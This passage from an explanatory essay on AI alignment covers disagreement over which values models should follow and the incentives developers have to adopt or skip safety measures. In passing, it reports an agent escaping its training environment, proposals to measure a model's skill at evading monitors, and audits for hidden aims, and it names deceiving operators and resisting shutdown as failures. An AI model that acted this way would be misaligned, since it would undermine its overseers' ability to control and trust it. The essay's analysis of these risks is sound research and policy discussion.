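| Treating people fairly | 173 | 4 | 0 |
| Seeming human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Restricting certain content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Trying to influence users' opinions | 12 | 5 | 265 |

49 per cent of participants mentioned truthfulness, but nobody asked an AI to be untruthful. The instructions averaged only 40 words, so people who did not mention a value may have taken it for granted. The smaller counts are rough, because two people who independently sorted a sample of the instructions agreed only moderately.

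Participants who all asked for the truth meant different things by it. Some wanted an AI to give the consensus of experts, others wanted it to present all sides and let users decide, and a few wanted it to give unpopular views that they thought other people were suppressing. These instructions lead to different answers when a user asks about a treatment that most doctors reject.

Better engineering could resolve some of the disagreement over restrictions. Some participants complained that a model had wrongly flagged their own fiction as harmful. A model that judged users' intentions better would satisfy them without upsetting anyone who wants restrictions, much as Weinberg hoped desalination would make arguments about watering lawns matter less. But other participants regarded the restrictions themselves as censorship, and a more accurate model would not change their minds.

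Disagreement about human-like behaviour may be easier to accommodate. Some people wanted warmth and emotional support, while others found this "very creepy". Many qualified their instructions with phrases such as "unless otherwise asked", so a developer could satisfy both groups by choosing a default and letting users change it.

A person's general values are a poor guide to what they think of AI. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) used provisional World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 national samples to sort them into 11 groups by their values, leaving out their opinions of AI. The share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged only from 49 to 62 per cent between groups, and most of the variation in opinion was within groups. The question was about AI in general, not how a model should behave, but the result is a reason not to assume that all religious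 people, or all liberals, want the same AI.

### People vary more than the models do

Developers usually learn what people want by showing them several answers and asking which is best, so they cannot learn about a preference that none of the answers satisfies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) tested how serious this problem is by showing people answers to everyday requests, written to reflect different values. For example, one answer to a grieving person might refer to their faith and another might not. The study included 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

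Zhang and colleagues placed people's choices on two scales that explain much of the variation in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from physical and economic security to self-expression. People's average positions clustered around the middle, but every country had many people towards each end. Almost all the English answers from 21 leading models were on the secular and self-expressive side, and the models' range covered only 41 per cent of people's scores.

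The survey may exaggerate how much values matter in everyday use, since Zhang and colleagues designed the answers to differ in values. It still reveals a fault in the usual method, in which a model writes each answer independently. When a model wrote four answers this way, at least one reflected traditional values only 15 per cent of the time. When it was asked to write four answers that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60 per cent. Training methods then learned people's different preferences much better, even though the answers came from one model instead of 21. Zhang and colleagues used the technique to collect 233,319 comparisons, which other researchers can use. This is ordinary technical progress with a clear measure, though it only shows people's disagreements and does not resolve them.

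### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic's Constitutional AI method trains a model by having an AI compare possible answers against a written list of principles, or constitution. Anthropic tried letting the public write this list. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose principles and vote on each other's proposals. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

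Software divided the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second, and a statement needed about 0.72 to get into the constitution. Suppose one group has 700 members and the other 300. A statement that 85 per cent of each group supports scores 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which is at the cut-off. If everyone in the larger group but only half of the smaller group supports a statement, overall support is still 85 per cent, but the score is only 0.5.

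*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers this objection, because a large group cannot outvote a smaller one that the software has identified. But the software identified only two groups in the whole country. A religious minority that made up 2 per cent of each group could unanimously oppose a principle and lower its score by only a few hundredths.

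Huang and colleagues then trained two models in the same way, one with the public's constitution and one with Anthropic's, so that any difference in behaviour would come from the principles. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

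| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias | Lower on all nine kinds tested | Higher on all nine |
| "Was the moon landing faked?" | Explained the evidence that it was real | Refused to answer |

Bias about disability was among the kinds of bias that fell most, which fits the public's concern with accessibility. The model with the public constitution did not move towards the left or the right, but its answers matched the opinions of every political group slightly less well, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. These results are encouraging evidence that developers can change a model's principles without making it less capable. However, Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution.

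The method left out the hardest disagreements. Some participants wanted an AI to put the common good above individual rights, others wanted the reverse, and neither statement reached the constitution. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between accepted principles. Training fills gaps like this one in a specification.

### OpenAI's consultations

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's preferences with the Model Spec, a specification the company had already published. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 sensitive requests and ranked four possible answers to each request. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness. The main differences were over political content,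 sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

The figure of 80 per cent may overstate how well the specification matches people's preferences. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, which could partly explain why it agreed with people. The participants also ranked the answers to each request without having to consider trade-offs between principles. Someone might approve of a model writing erotic fiction for adults without thinking about how to prevent children from accessing it.

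OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into changes to the Model Spec, postponed others, and rejected some on principle or because they were impractical. It did not show the participants the final proposals. In 2026 OpenAI described consultations like this as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. Such consultations give the company useful information, but the participants had no control over the result.

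*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI paper, examined the reasons behind people's choices. It published about 15,000 criteria, many written by participants, for judging answers to 986 contested requests. One request was for the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some criteria required the answer to avoid religious commentary, while another required it to explain the Islamic context, so no answer could satisfy everyone.

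Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter list for each request, with up to four popular criteria that did not conflict. They then used both lists to score new answers. The scores correctly predicted, a little over 60 per cent of the time, which of two answers an individual would prefer (guessing would give 50 per cent). They matched the crowd's average ranking about 75 per cent of the time. The average is easier to predict because many individual differences cancel out. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter list often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

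### When no option has a majority

A developer cannot always find out what the public wants through better surveys, because there may be no consistent answer. Suppose three equally large groups are choosing what the bank's model should do about the overcharged customers. Policy A is to tell the manager, B is to tell the regulator, and C is to tell the customers.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
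|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two to one. Groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C by the same margin. But groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A. Whichever policy the developer adopts, two-thirds of people would prefer the same alternative. If the developer holds two votes, their order decides the result. A vote between A and B, followed by one between the winner and C, produces C. Starting with B against C produces A, and starting with C against A produces B.

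In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. A reasonable rule should rank X above Y if everyone does. Its order for X and Y should depend only on how people rank those two. No one person's ranking should always decide the result. Arrow's theorem is that no rule can meet all three requirements for every possible set of rankings.

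The theorem applies to training on pooled human judgements, because a reward model gives every answer a single score and so always produces a consistent ranking. In the bank example, if raters compared every pair of policies equally often, all three would get the same score. The developer could not tell this result apart from one where no rater cared which policy the model followed.

Pooling raters' preferences can also put the less popular of two answers first. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A-B-C and 40 rank them B-C-A. A beats B by 60 to 40. But if all pairs appear equally often, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 70 per cent (40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C), so a standard reward model will score B above A. Without C, it would have scored A higher. The people who choose which answers raters see can therefore affect the result without changing anyone's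 opinion.

Arrow's theorem does not show that such conflicts are common. If people disagree only about how strict a model should be, and each prefers rules closer to their own ideal, the rule favoured by the person in the middle will beat any other in a majority vote. Asking how strongly people feel can also help, since Arrow's theorem applies only to rankings. PRISM did this by collecting ratings on a scale. But one person's 80 may mean the same as another's 60, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that ratings are harder than rankings to compare between people.

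### Whether technical and moral questions can be separated

Iason Gabriel divided alignment into a technical and an ethical part, but he did not think the two were independent. Dung adopts this division, which is much like MIRI's distinction between hitting a target and choosing one, and is an obvious way to keep these difficulties out of technical research. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale give an example of how the two parts are connected. Raters for one of OpenAI's early assistants considered whether its answers were helpful, honest and harmless. The training then combined their judgements into one score, which could not show whether a judgement reflected a moral conviction or a preference about style.

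Dung argues that even a purely technical result usually contains a value judgement. If researchers use ratings to show that a method makes models more helpful, their claim depends on what counts as help. Someone who thinks a long, demanding answer often helps people more than they realise could conclude from the same ratings that the method had failed. Researchers could avoid this by saying that a method works under a particular definition of helpfulness, but Dung finds that they seldom do. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* supports this with a review of 94 papers, most of which did not define values and used people's preferences in their place.

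LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects to dividing alignment into choosing values and putting them into a model, because both concern the model's objective. Alignment can also fail because people cannot see what a system is doing, or because it serves some people at the expense of others. Even if the bank's model had a perfect objective, the bank could hide the model's records from regulators or use the model in ways that harmed customers. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a problem of governance, which institutions have to keep managing. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and similarly define alignment as an ongoing process.

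LaCroix is right that two categories are too few, so adoption needs its own place among the seven subproblems. But researchers can still work on the technical parts separately. Huang and colleagues, for example, changed only the constitution and kept the training the same. LaCroix also claims that nobody can measure misalignment with a sufficiently complex objective, because any such measure could serve as a better objective. That goes too far, because people can often recognise a failure they could not have specified beforehand, and a partial measure can still be useful.

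### Agreeing on a procedure

People who disagree about a policy may still accept a fair way of choosing it. Seven councillors in Eurajoki voted against the nuclear waste repository, but the council's vote settled the matter. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argued in 2025 that AI alignment could work similarly. In LaCroix's account of their view, a system can count as aligned if people consider the process that set its goals legitimate, even if they would have chosen other goals.

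A fair procedure for choosing values is the most promising answer to lasting disagreement, and Arrow's theorem does not rule it out. Every voting rule has faults, but people can knowingly accept them. LaCroix replies that a fair process does not ensure that the model follows the chosen goals or that outsiders can check whether it does. Those are problems for reliable training and auditing, not reasons to give up on fair procedures. A more serious difficulty is that some people have more expertise, information and influence than others, which can make a process unfair even when everyone has a vote.

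There is also no agreement on who should decide which values AI follows. Eurajoki had a council with a legal right to decide. Anthropic chose to ask Americans and OpenAI chose people who could read English, although both companies' models affect people all over the world. A national parliament has a better claim to represent its own citizens, but it has no authority over users in other countries.

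### How much agreement preventing a catastrophe needs

Many people who work on alignment would reply that researchers can work on the worst dangers now and leave most of these disagreements to politics. People who argue about erotic fiction or polygyny can still agree that an AI should not deceive its operators, resist being shut down or kill people. The PRISM answers partly support this view, since 319 people asked for protection from harm and nobody asked for the opposite.

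The reply is convincing about what to prevent but less convincing about what people should give up to prevent it. Two people who want to avoid a catastrophe may disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of one justifies delaying a new medicine by a year. A rule that an AI must accept correction also has to specify whose correction counts. If a government orders a company to remove a model's safeguards and the company refuses, a rule against resisting human control does not settle whom the model should obey. A small set of shared prohibitions therefore gives auditors and trainers plenty to work on, but it is not enough for a complete specification, even for safety.

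### What researchers can do and what others must decide

Research can reduce disagreement caused by mistaken beliefs or poor communication. For example, a trial could test whether a model's refusal to discuss self-harm protects users or drives them to worse sources. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, which read the opinions of small groups of British people and drafted statements that all members might support. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views moved closer together. The groups discussed public policy rather than AI and did not necessarily reach agreement, but the method could be tried on a model's specification.

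Researchers can also build models that serve several viewpoints. Kirk and others have proposed "personalisation within bounds", in which users adjust a model as they like within limits set by the community. Progress is fairly easy to measure, for instance by the share of people whose preferences a model can learn. Another useful project would be to measure how closely a model follows its constitution, which Huang and colleagues could not do.

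Someone with the authority to decide must set these limits. Personalisation works well for tone, humour or religious comfort, because one user's choice has little effect on anyone else. It does not work in the case of the overcharged customers, because the manager, the regulator and the customers cannot each have their own version of what the model does. It also does not work for deciding how much risk to accept, which users need extra protection or which principle takes priority when two conflict. A survey can show the people making these decisions what the public thinks and whom each option would hurt, but it cannot give them the authority to decide.

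## Whether developers and governments adopt what research produces

The developer of the bank's model may skip a four-month audit even if it works. The developer pays for the delay, a rival may launch first, and most of the harm from a bad model would fall on the bank's customers, who have no say in the decision.

### Why each company gains by skipping a safety step

An invented example shows how two developers can both skip an audit even though they would earn more if both did it. Each would make $100 million from a new model if audits were free and nothing went wrong. The audit costs $30 million, including the delay. If only one company does it, that company loses $10 million of business to the rival, whose model goes on sale sooner. Each unaudited model also carries a risk of a scandal that hurts the whole industry, and this risk costs each company $20 million and the public $50 million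 on average.

| Earnings in $ million | Company B audits | Company B skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company A audits | A earns 70, B earns 70 | A earns 40, B earns 90 |
| Company A skips | A earns 90, B earns 40 | A earns 60, B earns 60 |

If B audits, A earns $90 million by skipping and $70 million by auditing. If B skips, A earns $60 million by skipping and $40 million by auditing. Either way, A earns $20 million more by skipping. B is in the same position, so both skip and earn $60 million each, when they could have earned $70 million each by auditing. The public loses $100 million on average. Economists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma.

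A fine for skipping an audit changes the outcome if it is more than $20 million and companies expect to pay it. If inspectors catch only half the offenders, the fine has to be more than $40 million. Paying companies to audit would also work, much as Posiva's help for Eurajoki made it easier for the municipality to accept a nuclear waste repository.

Researchers can get the same result by making the audit cheaper. If it cost $5 million, A would earn $95 million by auditing and $90 million by skipping when B audits. When B skips, A would earn $65 million by auditing and $60 million by skipping. Both would then audit without any rule, but only if the cost fell below $10 million. A research programme that halved the cost from $30 million to $15 million would not change either one's decision.

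The companies could also agree to audit and keep to the agreement without a regulator, provided each can see whether the other is auditing. A company that stops auditing gains $20 million in each round that its rival continues. If the rival notices after one round and stops too, both earn $10 million less in every later round, and after three of those rounds the company that cheated is worse off overall. If nobody notices for ten rounds, it gains $200 million before the losses begin.

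The example also depends on how worried the companies are. If A expected to lose more than $40 million from its own unaudited model, it would audit the model regardless of what B did. Developers who believe a misaligned model could kill everyone should therefore be willing to take care even if their rivals don't. But they may think the chance is small, or that a less careful rival would build such a model anyway.

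### Methods that companies adopted quickly

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an alignment method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, spread quickly because it also made products better. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published an early version in 2017. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Training the full-sized GPT-3 this way took less than 2 per cent of the computing power of its original training. OpenAI then used the method in ChatGPT, and other leading developers soon trained chatbots in much the same way.

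Safety filters have become cheaper too. The filters Anthropic tested in early 2025 blocked most attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons but added about 24 per cent to the cost of running the model. About a year later the company reported a version that added about 1 per cent.

Neither method makes a developer wait months before a launch, and users notice the benefit of human feedback immediately. It is harder to persuade developers to adopt audits for hidden aims, because if an audit finds nothing, customers get the same model four months later.

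### What companies promised and what they did

Several developers have published safety frameworks that explain what they will do if their models become dangerously capable. Anthropic published one of the first in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the framework's central promise, that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind.

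Anthropic kept some of its promises even when doing so was to its disadvantage. In May 2025 it switched on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. But in February 2026 it released a third version of the policy without the promise to pause (Anthropic, 2026). An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported.

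Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and has an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors. TIME reported that Anthropic would still consider a delay if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If two close rivals had such a policy, each could decide that the other was ahead, and neither would slow down. The policy also brought some benefit by introducing regular risk reports with outside review, which is partly why METR could examine the July report.

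According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the old policy as binding. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, but rivals have little reason to hold back because of a promise that a company can withdraw when keeping it becomes burdensome.

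OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, promised not to deploy very capable models until the company had built safeguards against severe harm. But OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Companies do sometimes slow down alone. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from the closed environment where it was training. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Presumably, such a visible failure made the company expect to lose more by carrying on.

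The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that in 2023 called for a pause on the largest training runs, asks a panel of experts to grade the companies. The table gives the three highest scores from *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) and *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026). Scores range from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

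| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |

The scores rose a little during 2025 and then stopped rising, while the models became much more capable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave no company more than a D+ for "existential safety", which covers preparation for the most extreme risks, and gave six of the nine an F. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The grades are expert opinions about policies and published evidence, and eWeek cautions that they do not certify how safely a particular model behaves in use.

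### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest requirements. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has extra duties if the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The company must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

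California's law, in force since January 2026, relies more on publicity. Large developers of the most powerful models must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also summarise for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This provision is useful because the worst known failures of 2026 happened inside companies. A similar New York law, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

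Neither state sets a minimum standard of safety. A developer in California can drop a promise from its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from removing its promise to pause. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, far below the $20 million a company gains by skipping the audit in the example. The EU's fines are large enough to matter, as 3 per cent of $30 billion in sales is $900 million. But to impose one, a regulator has to show that a company's testing was inadequate, and experts do not agree on how much testing is adequate. Better assurance methods would therefore strengthen the existing law without amending it.

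Some people would rather have strict liability, which makes developers pay for any harm their models cause, even if they took reasonable care. In the example, a company that had to pay the public's $50 million loss as well as its own $20 million would choose to audit. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work. It could also discourage developers from releasing models openly and encourage AI companies to move into their customers' businesses. A court also can't make a company pay more than it owns, even if a catastrophe costs more.

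Governments can also act without a new law. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 the US government asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities, then had OpenAI limit its preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while officials assessed it. Both companies complied. GPT-5.6 became available to the public on 9 July, so the government delayed the model but set no lasting standard for the next one.

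### Proposals to limit AI's abilities

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Each limit could be raised only after developers had shown that their safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the proposal as a starting point for shared standards. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

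They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text after the first stage of training. If the model typically gives the correct next word fragment a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model gives that fragment a higher probability, so its perplexity is lower. Researchers often quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

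Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks for a score. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, says GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

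Kaplan also argued that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on the first stage of training would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also wants developers to track a model's ability after all its training, its skill at evading monitors, and how much it speeds up AI research.

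Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how to cheat a perplexity limit. A model that never expects the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to real text containing one, but it could still be very capable. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so that progress could jump if the limit failed or a thief stole the methods. They still think the limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judged compliance, since it would give people more time and they could improve it later. That seems right, provided governments do not assume that limiting one stage of training limits AI as a whole.

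The British plan is broader. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says the compact should guarantee that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and incidents, that independent experts can check them, and that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. AISI will propose international standards. But The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI has also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Countries could therefore agree to guarantees that nobody yet knows how to meet. Chatham House's *How the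 UK should push for safer AI* (2026) adds that Britain needs the United States and China to take part.

The US and Chinese governments have agreed on very little in public. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, both countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this.

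"Human control" could mean that an officer studies each target for an hour or approves a list in ten seconds. Researchers could measure the difference by planting wrong targets in an exercise and counting how many the officer rejects. They cannot make either army hold the exercise or share the result with the other. The other proposals also depend on both research and politics.

| Proposal | What researchers would need to measure | What companies or governments would need to agree |
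|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's limits | A model's ability, and how well people can monitor it | Where the limits are, who checks them and what the penalties are |
| Kaplan's extra measures | Ability after all training, evasion of monitors, and the effect on AI research | To publish comparable figures and act on them |
| Manchester Compact | Whether people can notice and stop a failure | Common standards that include the United States and China |
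| US-China statements | Whether a person really controls a decision | Written terms and a way to check them |

Developers have made more progress on measuring AI development than on agreeing to slow it down. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's research AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company. It expects its figures to change if companies agree to slow down together, but measurement will not bring about that agreement.

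### Whether safety research slows the race or speeds it up

Better alignment methods should make safety rules easier to adopt, because companies and governments resist rules less when they are cheaper to follow. OpenAI's *AI policy window* makes a stronger claim, describing safety as "what allows progress to go further". That is good if the methods work, but if they only seem to work, companies will develop their systems further while those systems are still dangerous.

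Training with human feedback made models more helpful and less offensive, and it also made ChatGPT possible, which set off a race among the largest technology companies. Paul Christiano, one of the technique's inventors, argued in 2023 that holding it back would mostly have created problems for later, since people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up abruptly. Larsen and colleagues have a similar worry about unused training methods. Nobody can test what would have happened without ChatGPT, but companies would probably have found another way to turn language models into products within a few years.

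Even a method that works can leave the total risk unchanged. If it halves the risk from each new model, and the developer releases models twice as often, the risk per year is the same. Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Better safety methods were probably not the main cause of this speedup, since AI now does much of the development work, but safety methods have to improve quickly to keep up with it.

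Economists have had a similar argument about car safety. In 1975 Sam Peltzman claimed that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out its benefit. Later research found more benefit. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat-belt laws reduced deaths and that drivers did not noticeably take more risks. AI companies may be more inclined than drivers to take extra risks when safety improves, because they compete with each other and other people bear most of the danger.

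False comfort is the more serious problem. In the payoff example, a company that overestimates how much a clean test proves will also underestimate what it could lose by skipping the audit. METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so companies could already be making this mistake. But research can also encourage caution. OpenAI paused in September because it knew an agent had escaped, and AISI's briefing on the limits of current methods helped persuade Burnham to act.

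On balance, safety research probably eases the race when outsiders can check the results and when the method can show that a model is unsafe as well as that it is safe. An audit that a model can fail gives a regulator a reason to delay that model, whereas a training method that raises a safety score encourages everyone to continue, even if the score means little. A funder worried about haste should therefore not spend everything on training methods, even though they show the quickest progress.

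### A secret national project

Some people propose ending the race between companies by moving the most advanced AI work into one secret government project. This would remove the commercial pressure to skip an audit, and good security would make it harder for criminals or foreign spies to steal a dangerous model. But the project could worsen competition between countries.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued against a Manhattan Project for AI in The Economist in March 2025. The center announced the article in *Dan warns against a Manhattan Project for AI* (2025). In a paper that month with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, he argued that a project to build superintelligence rests on the assumption that rivals will accept permanent inferiority. He argued that China would be more likely to speed up its own work or sabotage the American project, and that the project would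 not stay secret because satellites can see huge data centres.

Secrecy also makes it easy to believe in a race that does not exist. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, but German leaders had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale programme. In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union might soon have hundreds of long-range nuclear missiles. In 1961 they counted four, when the United States had about forty. By then, fear of a "missile gap" had sped up the American programme.

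Governments can also underestimate a rival's progress. Shortly before the Soviet test of August 1949, American intelligence analysts thought a Soviet bomb was most likely in 1953. The competition in AI is real, since American and Chinese companies release rival models every few months. Secrecy adds uncertainty about the models they do not release and the safety steps they skip. Two governments in the position of companies A and B could keep a bargain only if each could see whether the other was auditing, and a secret project would prevent that.

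This objection applies fully to Hammond's plan for the government to train dangerous models in its own isolated data centres, because a rival country could not tell from outside whether the government was studying such a model or preparing to use it. The objection applies much less to a programme that only does alignment research, because such a programme can publish its methods and invite foreign scientists to test them.
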